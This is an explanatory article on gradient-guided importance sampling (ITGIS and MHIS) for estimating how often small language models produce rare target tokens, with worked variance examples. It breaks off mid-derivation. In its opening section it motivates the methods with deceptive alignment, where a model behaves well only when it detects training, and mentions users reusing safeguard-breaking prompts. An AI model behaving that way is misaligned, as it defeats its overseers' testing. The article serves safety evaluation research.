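# Gradient-guided importance sampling over input tokens for estimating rare language model outputs

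## What is being estimated, and why does random sampling fail?

Gradient-guided importance sampling over input tokens is a family of methods for estimating how often a language model produces an output that is too rare to turn up in ordinary random testing. The methods sample inputs from a distribution that favours those likely to trigger the output, then reweight the results to estimate the output's probability under the original distribution. They choose which inputs to favour using gradients, which measure how the model's scores respond to changes in its input. The two published methods are Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) and Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS). Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced both in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* while at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation.

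The most obvious reason to estimate such probabilities is the scale at which language models are used. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs thousands of times a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Evaluation sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Inputs that are rare in testing may also become common in deployment, because users search for prompts that break a model's safeguards and can reuse any they find. Wu and Hilton also consider a harder case, deceptive alignment, in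 which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is. They propose constructing an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in deployment, and then estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour under it. This requires a way to estimate very small probabilities.

### The problem in symbols

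A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words and sometimes punctuation marks or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Wu and Hilton ran their experiments on small transformers (the neural network design behind most current language models) with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given an input, such a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Here, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, whereas chat systems usually turn the logits into probabilities and use them to pick the next token at random.

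Write x for an input, M(x) for the token that the model outputs on x, and t for the target token, the output of interest. Write p for the input distribution, a complete specification of how likely each input is. The quantity to estimate is the true probability

P = Pr[M(x) = t], where x comes from p.

If Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i, then M(x) = t means that Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every other token i. The target logit must exceed all 48,261 others, so a high target logit is not enough if another logit is higher. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same definition.

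The model is deterministic, so the same input x always produces the same token. The set of inputs on which it outputs t is conventionally called the failure region, although t may be harmless. Only the draw of the input is random, and P is the sum of p(x) over the failure region. In much other work on rare outputs, including that of Liu and colleagues, one prompt is fixed and many answers are sampled at random.

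P therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution p, so changing p changes P even when the model stays the same. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of runaway and repetitive answers under their own artificial prompt distribution. They warn that the results are meant for controlled comparison and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The same warning applies to a P computed over random strings.

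A single output token is a modest target. A developer worried about one specific token could block it with a filter, as Wu and Hilton concede. The behaviours that worry people tend to involve long outputs or actions in the world. The general form of the problem covers these by replacing "the output is t" with any yes-or-no property of the output that a computer can check, such as whether a second model, when asked if a piece of code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". The single-token version is a clean test bed because checking for a hit (a sampled input that lies in the failure region) requires looking at only one token and doesn't depend on a judge whose verdicts could be disputed.

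### Input distributions with independent tokens

For P to have an exact value, p needs an exact definition. "Whatever users type" will not do, since nobody can write down the probability of a given prompt under it. Wu and Hilton use distributions in which every input has the same length k and each position gets its token independently of the others. Position i has its own distribution pᵢ over the vocabulary, and the probability of a whole input is the product

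p(x) = p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · pₖ(xₖ).

One of the eight distributions imitates random hexadecimal strings, which represent binary data using digits and the letters a to f. Each input has 33 tokens, all made up only of hexadecimal characters. Each token's probability matches its frequency in long random hexadecimal strings.

Another, more structured distribution produces prompts that follow the pattern "A for … R for … C for …" through the letters of ARCTHEORY, then end with one more letter and a final "for". Each gap holds a random token that starts with the corresponding letter, with common English tokens more likely, and the last letter is uniformly random. One published sample begins "A for American R for Return C for crack" and ends with "V for". Of the 29 positions, 19 are fixed. The positions are still independent, because pᵢ at a fixed position puts all its probability on a single token.

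When input positions are independent, an input can be drawn one position at a time, and its exact probability is the product of k numbers. Methods that reweight their samples need this probability. But the resulting inputs are unrealistic. English words drawn this way produce sequences like "is invent School not found from", which resembles nothing a user would send. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center described the independence assumption as pretty restrictive and expected later work to move beyond it.

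Even with such a simple p, summing p(x) over every input in the failure region is infeasible. If each of the 33 hexadecimal positions could hold only one of sixteen single characters, there would still be 16^33 possible inputs, or about 5 × 10^39.

### Inputs as one-hot vectors

A gradient measures the effect of small continuous changes, but a token can't change continuously, since it is either "house" or some other token. A gradient can still be computed because of how the model receives its input.

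If the tokens of the vocabulary are numbered from 1 to |V|, the one-hot vector of token v is a list of |V| numbers with a 1 in place v and 0 everywhere else. An input of k tokens is then a table with k rows and |V| columns, where each row is the one-hot vector of one token. The model first multiplies this table by a matrix of learned numbers, and the multiplication also works when the table contains other real numbers, such as 0.7. The target logit Mₜ is therefore a function of k × |V| real numbers, although these numbers correspond to actual text only when every row is one-hot. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) builds a general sampling algorithm on the observation that many functions on discrete inputs can be extended to differentiable functions of real inputs.

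The gradient of Mₜ with respect to x is a second table of the same shape. Its entry g(i, v) is the rate at which the target logit rises as the number for token v at position i increases. Replacing token a with token b at position i takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so to a first approximation

change in Mₜ ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

For example, suppose position 5 holds "horse", which has a gradient entry of 0.3, and "house" has an entry of 0.8 at that position. Replacing "horse" with "house" should then raise the target logit by about 0.5.

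*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the same difference to find the single-character changes that most worsen a text classifier's predictions. This takes little computation, because one forward pass (running the model on the input) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give an estimate for every possible swap at every position. Testing the swaps directly would take a forward pass for each. With 33 positions and 48,262 tokens, the two passes give about 1.6 million estimates.

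These predictions are only estimates. The gradient gives the slope at the starting point, but a swap is a full-sized jump, so the prediction can be badly wrong if the logit curves in between. Adding up the predictions for several swaps also ignores any interaction between them. The method uses the gradient of the target logit because the event "the model outputs t" has no useful gradient. The event is either true or false, and a small change in the input doesn't affect it except right at the edge of the failure region. The logit has a useful gradient even at inputs far from any hit.

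### The cost of counting hits

Naive sampling estimates P without gradients. It draws n inputs from p, runs the model on each, counts how many produce the target token, and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is P. The same samples can be used for every target token, since each input counts toward whichever token the model produces.

The trouble is the spread. Each draw contributes 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of P(1 − P). The average of n independent draws has variance P(1 − P)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

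√(P(1 − P)/n) / P = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP) for small P.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of hits in the sample, which is nP on average. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, and therefore about 100/P inputs, or a billion when P = 10^-7. Liu and colleagues suggest a looser standard, on the order of 10^6 samples for a probability around 10^-5, which gives about ten hits and a relative error of roughly 30%.

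Wu and Hilton gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 2^16 = 65,536 model calls and chose target tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With n = 65,536, naive sampling performs as follows.

| True probability P | Expected hits | Chance of no hit at all | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 66 | practically 0 | 0.12 |
| 10^-5 | 0.66 | 52% | 1.2 |
| 10^-7 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 12 |
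| 10^-9 | 0.00007 | 99.99% | 124 |

At P = 10^-7, about 152 runs out of 153 return an estimate of exactly 0. The remaining run almost certainly has a single hit and returns 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these outcomes average to the right answer, but no individual run is accurate. Wu and Hilton say that naive sampling would almost never give a positive estimate in their range. That holds for most of the range, but near the top, at about 10^-5, the chance of at least one hit is about one half.

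Zero hits is decent evidence that P is below 4.6 × 10^-5, because if P were that high, a sample of this size would have no hits only one time in twenty. But it gives almost no information about how far below that P is. The chance of zero hits is 99.3% when P is 10^-7 and almost 100% when P is 10^-20, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart. At a billion inputs a day, though, the first means a hundred failures daily and the second means one in a few hundred million years.

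The expected number of hits grows only in proportion to the number of samples. To get reference values for testing their methods, Wu and Hilton ran naive sampling with 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and input distribution. This yields about 430 hits at P = 10^-7, with a relative error of about 5%. At 10^-9 it yields about four hits and an error near 50%, so the reference values are imprecise for the smallest probabilities. The models were transformers with at most four layers, small enough to run billions of times.

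OpenAI faces the same problem when it predicts how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how it takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new one write the next reply. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The expected count is 0.1, so about nine in ten such simulations would contain no example. For future versions, they suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

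## How can sampling from a different distribution give the right probability?

Importance sampling makes this kind of correction exact. It draws inputs from a second distribution q, the proposal distribution, under which the target token appears more often than under p. It then weights each hit by the input's probability under p divided by its probability under q. If q produces an input a thousand times as often as p does, a hit on that input counts for one thousandth.

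### The identity and its condition

Let h(x) be 1 if x is a hit and 0 otherwise. P is then the sum of p(x)h(x) over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The sum on the right is an average over inputs drawn from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. So to estimate P, draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ from q and compute

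P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xⱼ) h(xⱼ).

With q = p every weight is 1, and this is naive sampling again.

The division is defined only where q(x) is positive. The expected value of P̂ is therefore the sum of q(x)w(x)h(x) over the inputs that q can produce, which is the probability under p of the hits among them. This equals P, making the estimate unbiased, if q can produce every input in the failure region that p can produce. If q leaves out hits that make up 30% of P, the estimate averages 0.7P, however many samples one draws.

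Leaving out misses does no harm because they contribute 0. But nobody knows in advance which inputs are misses, so the safe choice is a q that is positive wherever p is, which Owen (2018) calls a "safe harbour" in *Monte Carlo*. Even when q is positive throughout the failure region, the estimate can still be misleading in any realistic number of samples if q gives part of that region a minuscule probability.

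Using the identity requires drawing from q and computing p(x)/q(x) for every hit, which Parulekar and Liu list among the drawbacks of these methods. If every computed p(x) is twice its true value, the estimate will also be twice what it should be. When the positions are independent under both p and q, the weight p(x)/q(x) is the product of one ratio per position.

### Variance and the ideal proposal

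Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee, since naive sampling has it too. What matters is the variance. The variance of one term w(x)h(x) is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, and averaging n independent terms divides this by n:

Var(P̂) = (1/n) · [ Σ p(x)²/q(x) − P² ], where the sum runs over the failure region.

Dividing by P² gives the squared relative error, which can be rewritten in a more telling form. Let H be the hit rate, the probability that a draw from q is a hit. Let C be the standard deviation of the weights among those hits, divided by their mean. Then

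(relative error)² = (1/n) · [ (1 + C²)/H − 1 ].

A proposal can therefore be bad because it produces few hits (small H) or because its hits have very unequal weights (large C). Naive sampling has equal weights, but its hit rate is only P. For a relative error of 10%, n must be 100 times the expression in square brackets.

That expression is zero only if every sample is a hit and all hits have the same weight. Equal weights mean that q is proportional to p inside the failure region. The ideal proposal is therefore p restricted to the failure region:

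q*(x) = p(x)/P if x is a hit, and 0 otherwise.

Every weight then equals P, so a single sample gives P with no error. But the formula for q* contains P, so one would need the answer before starting, as Biondini (2015) points out in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*. Drawing from q* is also hard because it requires finding hits and sampling them in the right proportions.

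### Tilting

The practical substitute for q* uses a score s(x), a number that one can compute for any input and that tends to be higher when the input is closer to being a hit. The target logit is an obvious candidate. Tilting multiplies p by an exponential of the score and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T).

The temperature T is a positive number that sets the strength of the tilt. If one input scores T higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, about 2.7. An exponential is never zero, so a tilted q can produce every input that p can and always meets the condition for unbiasedness.

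Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, used tilted distributions to estimate how often a running total of random numbers leaves an interval at the top rather than the bottom. He also worked out which strength of tilt is best as the top boundary moves far away. ITGIS and MHIS both use tilted proposals, but differ from each other in the score and in how they draw from q.

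Why an exponential, and not some other increasing function of the score? The usual justification involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution r is from another distribution p:

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(x) · log( r(x)/p(x) ).

It is zero when r and p are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so KL(r‖p) and KL(p‖r) generally differ. Now suppose one wants a distribution r with a high expected score that also stays close to p. A natural way to trade these off is to maximise

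(expected score under r) − T · KL(r‖p).

The unique maximiser is the tilted distribution q. Wu and Hilton mention this in a footnote, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the definition of q gives s(x) = T log Z + T log(q(x)/p(x)). Substituting this into the expected score, the terms containing p cancel, and the quantity to maximise becomes

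T log Z − T · KL(r‖q).

The first term doesn't depend on r, and KL(r‖q) is smallest, at zero, when r = q.

This property makes q the best compromise between a high score and closeness to p at a given T. But it does not give q the lowest variance, and it can't compensate for a score that is only weakly related to hits.

Tilting does lead to the ideal proposal for one score, s(x) = h(x), which is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that, with this score, q approaches q* as T falls towards 0. But this score is useless for searching, because every miss gets the same score. A graded score such as a logit shows which misses are nearly hits, but it also ranks the hits. As T falls towards 0, q therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring inputs and gives little probability to the rest of the failure region, which may contain nearly all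 of P.

### An example with 20 positions

Suppose an input has 20 positions, and each independently holds the token "a" with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the model outputs the target token exactly when at least 12 positions hold "a". A typical input has two. The true probability is a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(20, m) · 0.1^m · 0.9^(20−m) for m = 12 to 20,

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m positions out of 20. This comes to 5.81 × 10^-8. Naive sampling would need 1.72 billion inputs for a relative error of 10%.

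If the score is the number of "a"s, tilting multiplies the probability of "a" at each position by exp(1/T), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Raising the probability of "a" from 0.1 to 0.6 means raising its odds from 1/9 to 3/2, a factor of 13.5, so T = 1/ln 13.5 ≈ 0.384. The other tokens share the remaining 0.4 in the same proportions as before.

The tilted distribution maximises the expected score minus the penalty. At this T, p has an expected score of 2 and no penalty, for a total of 2.0. A distribution that always produces twenty "a"s has a score of 20 and a penalty of 17.7, for a total of 2.3. The tilted distribution has an expected score of 12 and a penalty of 5.8, for a total of 6.2.

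Each "a" contributes a factor of 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 to the weight, and each other token contributes 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. An input with m "a"s therefore has the weight

w = (1/6)^m · 2.25^(20−m).

| Number of "a"s | Probability under p | Probability under q | Weight of each sample | Share of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | almost 1 | 40.4% | not needed (miss) | 0 |
| 12 | 5.42 × 10^-8 | 18.0% | 3.02 × 10^-7 | 93.3% |
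| 13 | 3.71 × 10^-9 | 16.6% | 2.24 × 10^-8 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 2.06 × 10^-10 | 12.4% | 1.66 × 10^-9 | 0.35% |
| 15 or more | 9.5 × 10^-12 | 12.6% | at most 1.23 × 10^-10 | 0.02% |

Multiplying the probability under q by the weight gives the probability under p. For example, when m = 12, 0.180 × 3.02 × 10^-7 is 5.42 × 10^-8.

Squaring each weight, multiplying by the probability under q, and adding up the rows for hits gives 1.645 × 10^-14. Dividing by P² gives 4.86, and subtracting 1 gives 3.86, which is the variance divided by P². A relative error of 10% therefore takes 386 samples, about 4.5 million times fewer than naive sampling needs.

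About 230 of those 386 samples should be hits, and about 69 should have exactly twelve "a"s. Those 69 determine nearly the whole estimate, because each extra "a" divides a sample's weight by 13.5. The tilt still falls short of the ideal proposal, which would produce exactly twelve "a"s in 93% of its samples.

Biondini works through a similar case, the chance of at least 85 heads in 100 fair coin flips, which is 2.4 × 10^-13. The best single bias for the coin is 0.85, which makes 85 heads the average outcome. Sampling with this bias needs about 540 samples for a 10% error, while naive sampling needs about 4 × 10^14. In both examples, the best tilt centres the samples on the most likely way for the event to happen, which is to just reach the threshold.

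### Too hot or too cold

The same calculation works for any temperature. The fourth column below shows 1 + C², the factor by which unequal weights raise the cost.

| Chance of "a" under q | T | Hit rate | 1 + C² | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no tilt) | infinite | 0.000006% | 1 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 0.01% | 1.05 | 1.0 million |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 2,400 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 60% | 2.9 | 386 |
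| 0.8 | 0.28 | 99% | 39 | 3,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 99.99% | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | practically 100% | 8 × 10^10 | 8 trillion |

When T is too high, q stays close to p, and few or none of the samples are hits. Any hits have similar weights, so the problem is easy to see from the hit count.

When T is too low, almost every sample is a hit, but the samples have far too many "a"s, and the inputs that make up most of P hardly ever appear. In the last row, an input with exactly twelve "a"s has a weight of about 4,900 and is drawn with probability about 10^-11. With 65,536 samples, nine runs in ten would contain no input with fewer than sixteen "a"s. Their estimates would typically be around 3 × 10^-13, nearly 200,000 times too low. Very rarely, a run would draw an input with twelve "a"s and return a huge overestimate, which keeps the estimator unbiased. By the variance formula, this proposal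 is about 4,500 times worse than naive sampling.

A high hit rate is therefore no evidence of a good proposal.

### Choosing the temperature without knowing P

The best T in the example comes from the variance formula. For a real model, we can't evaluate that formula because it requires a sum over the failure region.

One alternative is to choose the proposal closest to q* in KL divergence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for a related problem, estimating the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They made harmful answers more likely by altering the model's internal activations, then used samples from a range of these altered models to estimate which was closest to the ideal. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the 20-position example,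 minimising KL(q*‖q) would set the chance of "a" to 0.604, almost the same value as minimising the variance gives.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the distribution of interest from the proposal. If q* is the distribution of interest, naive sampling needs roughly exp(KL(q*‖p)) = 1/P samples, about 17 million here, which is also the number of draws in which one hit is expected. The tilt to 0.6 needs about 4. These order-of-magnitude estimates are too rough for planning a run, because Owen calculates that a 95% guarantee from the theorem would require multiplying them by 6.55 × 10^12.

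Wu and Hilton used a simpler method. They tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that gave the most accurate estimates on 100 easier target tokens, whose true probabilities lay between 10^-5 and 10^-3. They repeated this for each method, model and input distribution, and the chosen values ranged from 0.30 to 5. The example suggests how many extra samples this shortcut could require. If eight "a"s were enough to trigger the target, P would be about 4 × 10^-4 and the best tilt would raise the probability of "a" to about 0.4. Reusing that temperature for the twelve-"a" target takes about 2,400 samples, six times the 386 needed with the best temperature, though still vastly fewer than naive sampling needs. Wu and Hilton expected that tuning on more and rarer tokens would help moderately.

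### Tilting the wrong things

The example favors tilting because every position matters equally and the score exactly determines the output. Suppose the input had ten more positions with no effect on the output, and the proposal raised the probability of "a" to 0.6 there too. The hit rate wouldn't change, but each extra position would multiply the weight by a random factor of 1/6 or 2.25. Each would roughly double the number of samples needed, and all ten would raise it from 386 to about 610,000.

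Owen ran into this problem when estimating the chance that a simulated software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average produced plenty of late projects, but one sample out of 10,000 held 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better, giving an estimate of 3.2 × 10^-5 with about 1,200 times less variance than naive sampling.

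Even a well-chosen tilt becomes less efficient relative to the ideal proposal as events get rarer. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beyond exponential tilting* for events driven by small Gaussian noise. Their formula implies that the number of samples needed grows roughly as the square root of log(1/P), so going from 10^-5 to 10^-20 only about doubles it. But the proof assumes that the event has a smooth boundary and can be reached in one way that is much more likely than the others. They warn that the same tilt can have a higher variance than naive sampling when no one way dominates. Neither assumption is guaranteed for a language model, because its inputs are discrete and quite different token sequences may lead to the same output.

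## How does ITGIS tilt each token separately?

Tilting p by the target logit has a practical drawback. The logit depends on all the tokens at once, so the tilted distribution no longer has independent positions, and there is no easy way to draw an input from it. ITGIS instead gives each token at each position its own score and tilts every position by those scores alone. The proposal distribution then has the same product form as p:

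q(x) = q₁(x₁) · q₂(x₂) · … · qₖ(xₖ).

This makes inputs easy to draw and to weight, but such a q can't make the probability of one token depend on another.

### One backward pass scores every token

The scores come from the gradient table g(i, v) described earlier. Each token has an embedding, which is its row in the matrix that multiplies the one-hot vectors. In the small models that Parulekar and Liu describe, an embedding is a list of 512 numbers.

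For each position i, the backward pass computes a list rᵢ of 512 numbers, the rates at which the target logit changes with each number in that position's embedding. The table entry for token v is then

g(i, v) = (embedding of v) · rᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is why one backward pass is enough: once it has produced these lists, a single matrix multiplication gives every score.

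The predicted effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is g(i, b) − g(i, a), but ITGIS can use g(i, b) alone because g(i, a) is the same for every b. Adding a constant c to every score at a position multiplies each tilted probability there by exp(c/T), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels this factor. For example, the tilt is the same whether "horse" and "house" score 0.3 and 0.8 or 10.3 and 10.8. Grathwohl and colleagues do subtract g(i, a) because their sampler uses the scores to choose the position to change as well as the new token. Adding a constant to the scores at only one position would change the probability of choosing that position.

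The scores are linear approximations, and their accuracy depends on how the model behaves between one-hot inputs, where no text exists. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but the slope of x² is 0 at 0 and 2 at 1, while the true change is 1. Grathwohl and colleagues advise choosing, among functions that agree at the discrete inputs, the one whose gradient changes most slowly, but a trained language model usually leaves no choice because its architecture fixes the function. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation*, warn that such gradients may give no effective guidance, and they build a substitute that does not need them. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) keeps the gradient but, unlike ITGIS, penalises tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's,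 since the approximation is accurate only nearby.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the scores on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They searched for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside the model, picking token swaps from the same kind of gradient table. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 best-scored tokens, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, although the best ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. Among replacements drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, well-scored tokens improved the prompt more often than others. Some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, scored too low. These results may not carry over exactly, because the target was a feature inside a larger model rather than an output logit, but they suggest that a score from a single input is a weak guide.

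ITGIS averages the scores over many inputs, which reduces errors that vary between inputs but not errors that are the same for every input.

### Two definitions that depend on each other

Wu and Hilton define the tilted distribution at position i as

qᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The score is the average gradient entry:

sᵢ(v) = average of g(i, v) over inputs drawn from q.

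The temperature T is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls how randomly a chat system picks its next token (Wu, 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*). A token with probability 0 under pᵢ also has probability 0 under qᵢ, so fixed positions stay fixed and a hexadecimal string stays hexadecimal.

The definitions are circular because computing q requires the scores, and computing the scores requires inputs drawn from q. Averaging over p would avoid this, but it would measure what each token contributes in typical inputs, which almost never produce the target token. A token may matter much more in the unusual inputs that come close to producing it.

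For example, suppose the target logit rises by 2T if position 1 holds "New", by 2T if position 2 holds "York", and by another 10T if both do. Each word has a probability of 1% under p. The average gradient for "New" is then

s₁(New) = 2T + 10T · q₂(York),

and the score for "York" has the same form. Under p the second term is only 0.1T, because "York" is rare. The score is therefore 2.1T, which raises the probability of "New" to about 8%. "York" rises equally, so the next score is higher. Repeating the calculation gives 14%, 23%, 42%, 84% and 99.7%. Scores averaged over p would have stopped at 8%.

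This works only because each word helps a little by itself. Without the two separate contributions of 2T, the same calculation stalls at about 1.1%, even though a proposal that nearly always produces "New York" would also satisfy both definitions. So the definitions can have more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one the calculation reaches.

### When the contributions simply add up

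The circularity disappears if the target logit is a constant plus a separate contribution from each token:

Mₜ(x) = c + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂) + … + aₖ(xₖ).

Written in terms of one-hot vectors, this is a linear function, and its gradient entry g(i, v) is aᵢ(v) at every input. The score is therefore aᵢ(v) whatever q is, and a single backward pass finds it without error. Multiplying the tilted positions together gives

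q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(a₁(x₁)/T) · … · exp(aₖ(xₖ)/T) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". This is exactly the distribution that results from tilting whole inputs by the target logit. Treating the positions separately loses nothing.

The earlier example, where the target token appears when at least 12 of 20 positions hold "a", is of this kind if the target logit is the number of "a"s. The score is then 1 for "a" and 0 for every other token. At T = 0.384, ITGIS raises the probability of "a" from 0.1 to 0.6 at every position, the same tilt that gave a 10% error with only 386 samples.

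An additive logit guarantees only the form of the tilt. The temperature may still be wrong, and an input counts as a hit only if the target logit exceeds all the others. Real transformers also mix information between positions, so the formula is at best approximate for them.

### The loop

To deal with the circular definitions, ITGIS starts with a rough proposal and improves it while sampling. Wu and Hilton used 2^8 = 256 batches of 256 inputs, or 65,536 inputs in total. All scores start at zero, and each batch goes through the same steps:

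1. Compute q from the current scores. For the first batch, zero scores make q equal to p.
2. Draw 256 inputs from q, one position at a time.
3. Run the model on each input and check whether it outputs the target token.
4. Add up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the hits and divide by 256. This is the batch's estimate of P.
5. Compute the gradient table for every input, hit or miss, and average the 256 tables.
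6. Update the scores with this average and move on to the next batch.

The final estimate is the unweighted mean of the 256 batch estimates. Because the gradients are for a single target token's logit, ITGIS, unlike naive sampling, needs a separate run for each target token.

Step 6 uses an exponentially weighted moving average. If ŝ⁽ʲ⁾ is the average gradient table from batch j, the new scores are

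s⁽ʲ⁾ = (ŝ⁽ʲ⁾ + 0.9 ŝ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + 0.81 ŝ⁽ʲ⁻²⁾ + …) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …).

Each table has 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. Late in the run, the seven most recent batches hold about half of the total weight, so gradients from the first, badly aimed proposals soon have little effect on the scores.

The moving average also makes the proposal less noisy. If the batches have independent errors of equal size, it is about as precise as a plain average of 19 batches. Suppose 33 positions have no effect on the output, but their estimated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3T. Each position then multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly exp(0.3²), and together they multiply it by about 20. Averaging over the equivalent of 19 batches makes the errors 4.4 times smaller, and the factor falls to about 1.2. At a lower temperature, the same errors increase the number of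 samples needed even more, because the tilt depends on the score divided by T.

### Why every batch is unbiased

The average of the batch estimates is unbiased, even though the proposal changes throughout the run and depends on random samples. The proposal for batch j depends only on the gradients from batches 1 to j − 1. Once those batches are complete, q is a fixed distribution, and the inputs of batch j are independent draws from it. The exponential tilt also keeps q positive wherever p is, so the importance sampling identity applies and the expected value of the batch estimate is P. Since this holds for every possible outcome of the earlier batches, it also holds on average over them.

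The gradients of batch j affect only later proposals. If the program updated the scores before computing the weights for batch j, it would compute them with the new q instead of the distribution that produced the inputs, and the guarantee would fail.

Early gradients shape later proposals, so the batches are dependent. Their estimates are still uncorrelated, because a later batch's expected error is zero whatever error an earlier batch made. Owen and Zhou (2019) show this for adaptive schemes in general in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*. The variance of the final output is therefore the sum of the 256 batch variances divided by 256².

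### Early batches count as much as late ones

The moving average gradually reduces the weight of early gradients, but the final output weights early and late estimates equally, including the estimate from the first batch, which uses naive sampling with 256 inputs.

The effect is extreme in the example with 20 positions, because the proposal is already right in the second batch. The last 255 batches alone would estimate P = 5.81 × 10^-8 with a relative error of about 0.8%. The first batch almost never contains a hit, so it usually contributes zero and makes the final estimate 0.4% too low. In about one run in 67,000, it does contain a hit, which has a weight of 1 and makes the final estimate more than 260 times too high. These rare runs raise the relative error of the whole method, in the standard sense used so far, from 0.8% to about 100%.

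Leaving out the first batch would remove the problem and keep the estimate unbiased. More generally, when batches get better over time, the best weights are inversely proportional to the batch variances, but these are unknown during a run. Owen and Zhou advise against estimating them from the samples. A batch that misses the hits with large importance weights tends to have both a low estimate and a low apparent variance, so it would get too much weight and pull the result down. A batch without hits would appear to have zero variance.

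They recommend fixed weights instead, with batch j weighted in proportion to √j. If the variance of batch j is proportional to 1/jʸ, for some y between 0 and 1, this square root rule gives at most 12.5% more variance than the best possible weights. With 256 batches and y = 1, equal weights would give about three times the best possible variance. In the example with 20 positions, where the improvement is much more sudden than their model assumes, the square root rule would still cut the relative error from about 100% to 9.5%.

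Weighting the batches equally causes little error in a typical run. If the first 20 batches find nothing and the other 236 are accurate, the estimate is about 8% too low, which is small for a method meant to distinguish 10^-6 from 10^-8.

### Three matching tokens

A much larger error can arise when the output depends on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The consequences are easy to calculate if we extend this example to three tokens.

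Suppose each position holds one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, and the model outputs the target token exactly when the last three tokens match. Any particular triple, such as "house house house", has probability 10^-9. There are 1,000 matching triples, so P = 10^-6.

Suppose also that the target logit rises by b for each matching pair among the last three positions. For the last position, the gradient entry of "house" is then b for each of the other two positions that holds "house". Its average over q is

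s(house) = b · (probability of "house" at one of the other positions + its probability at the other).

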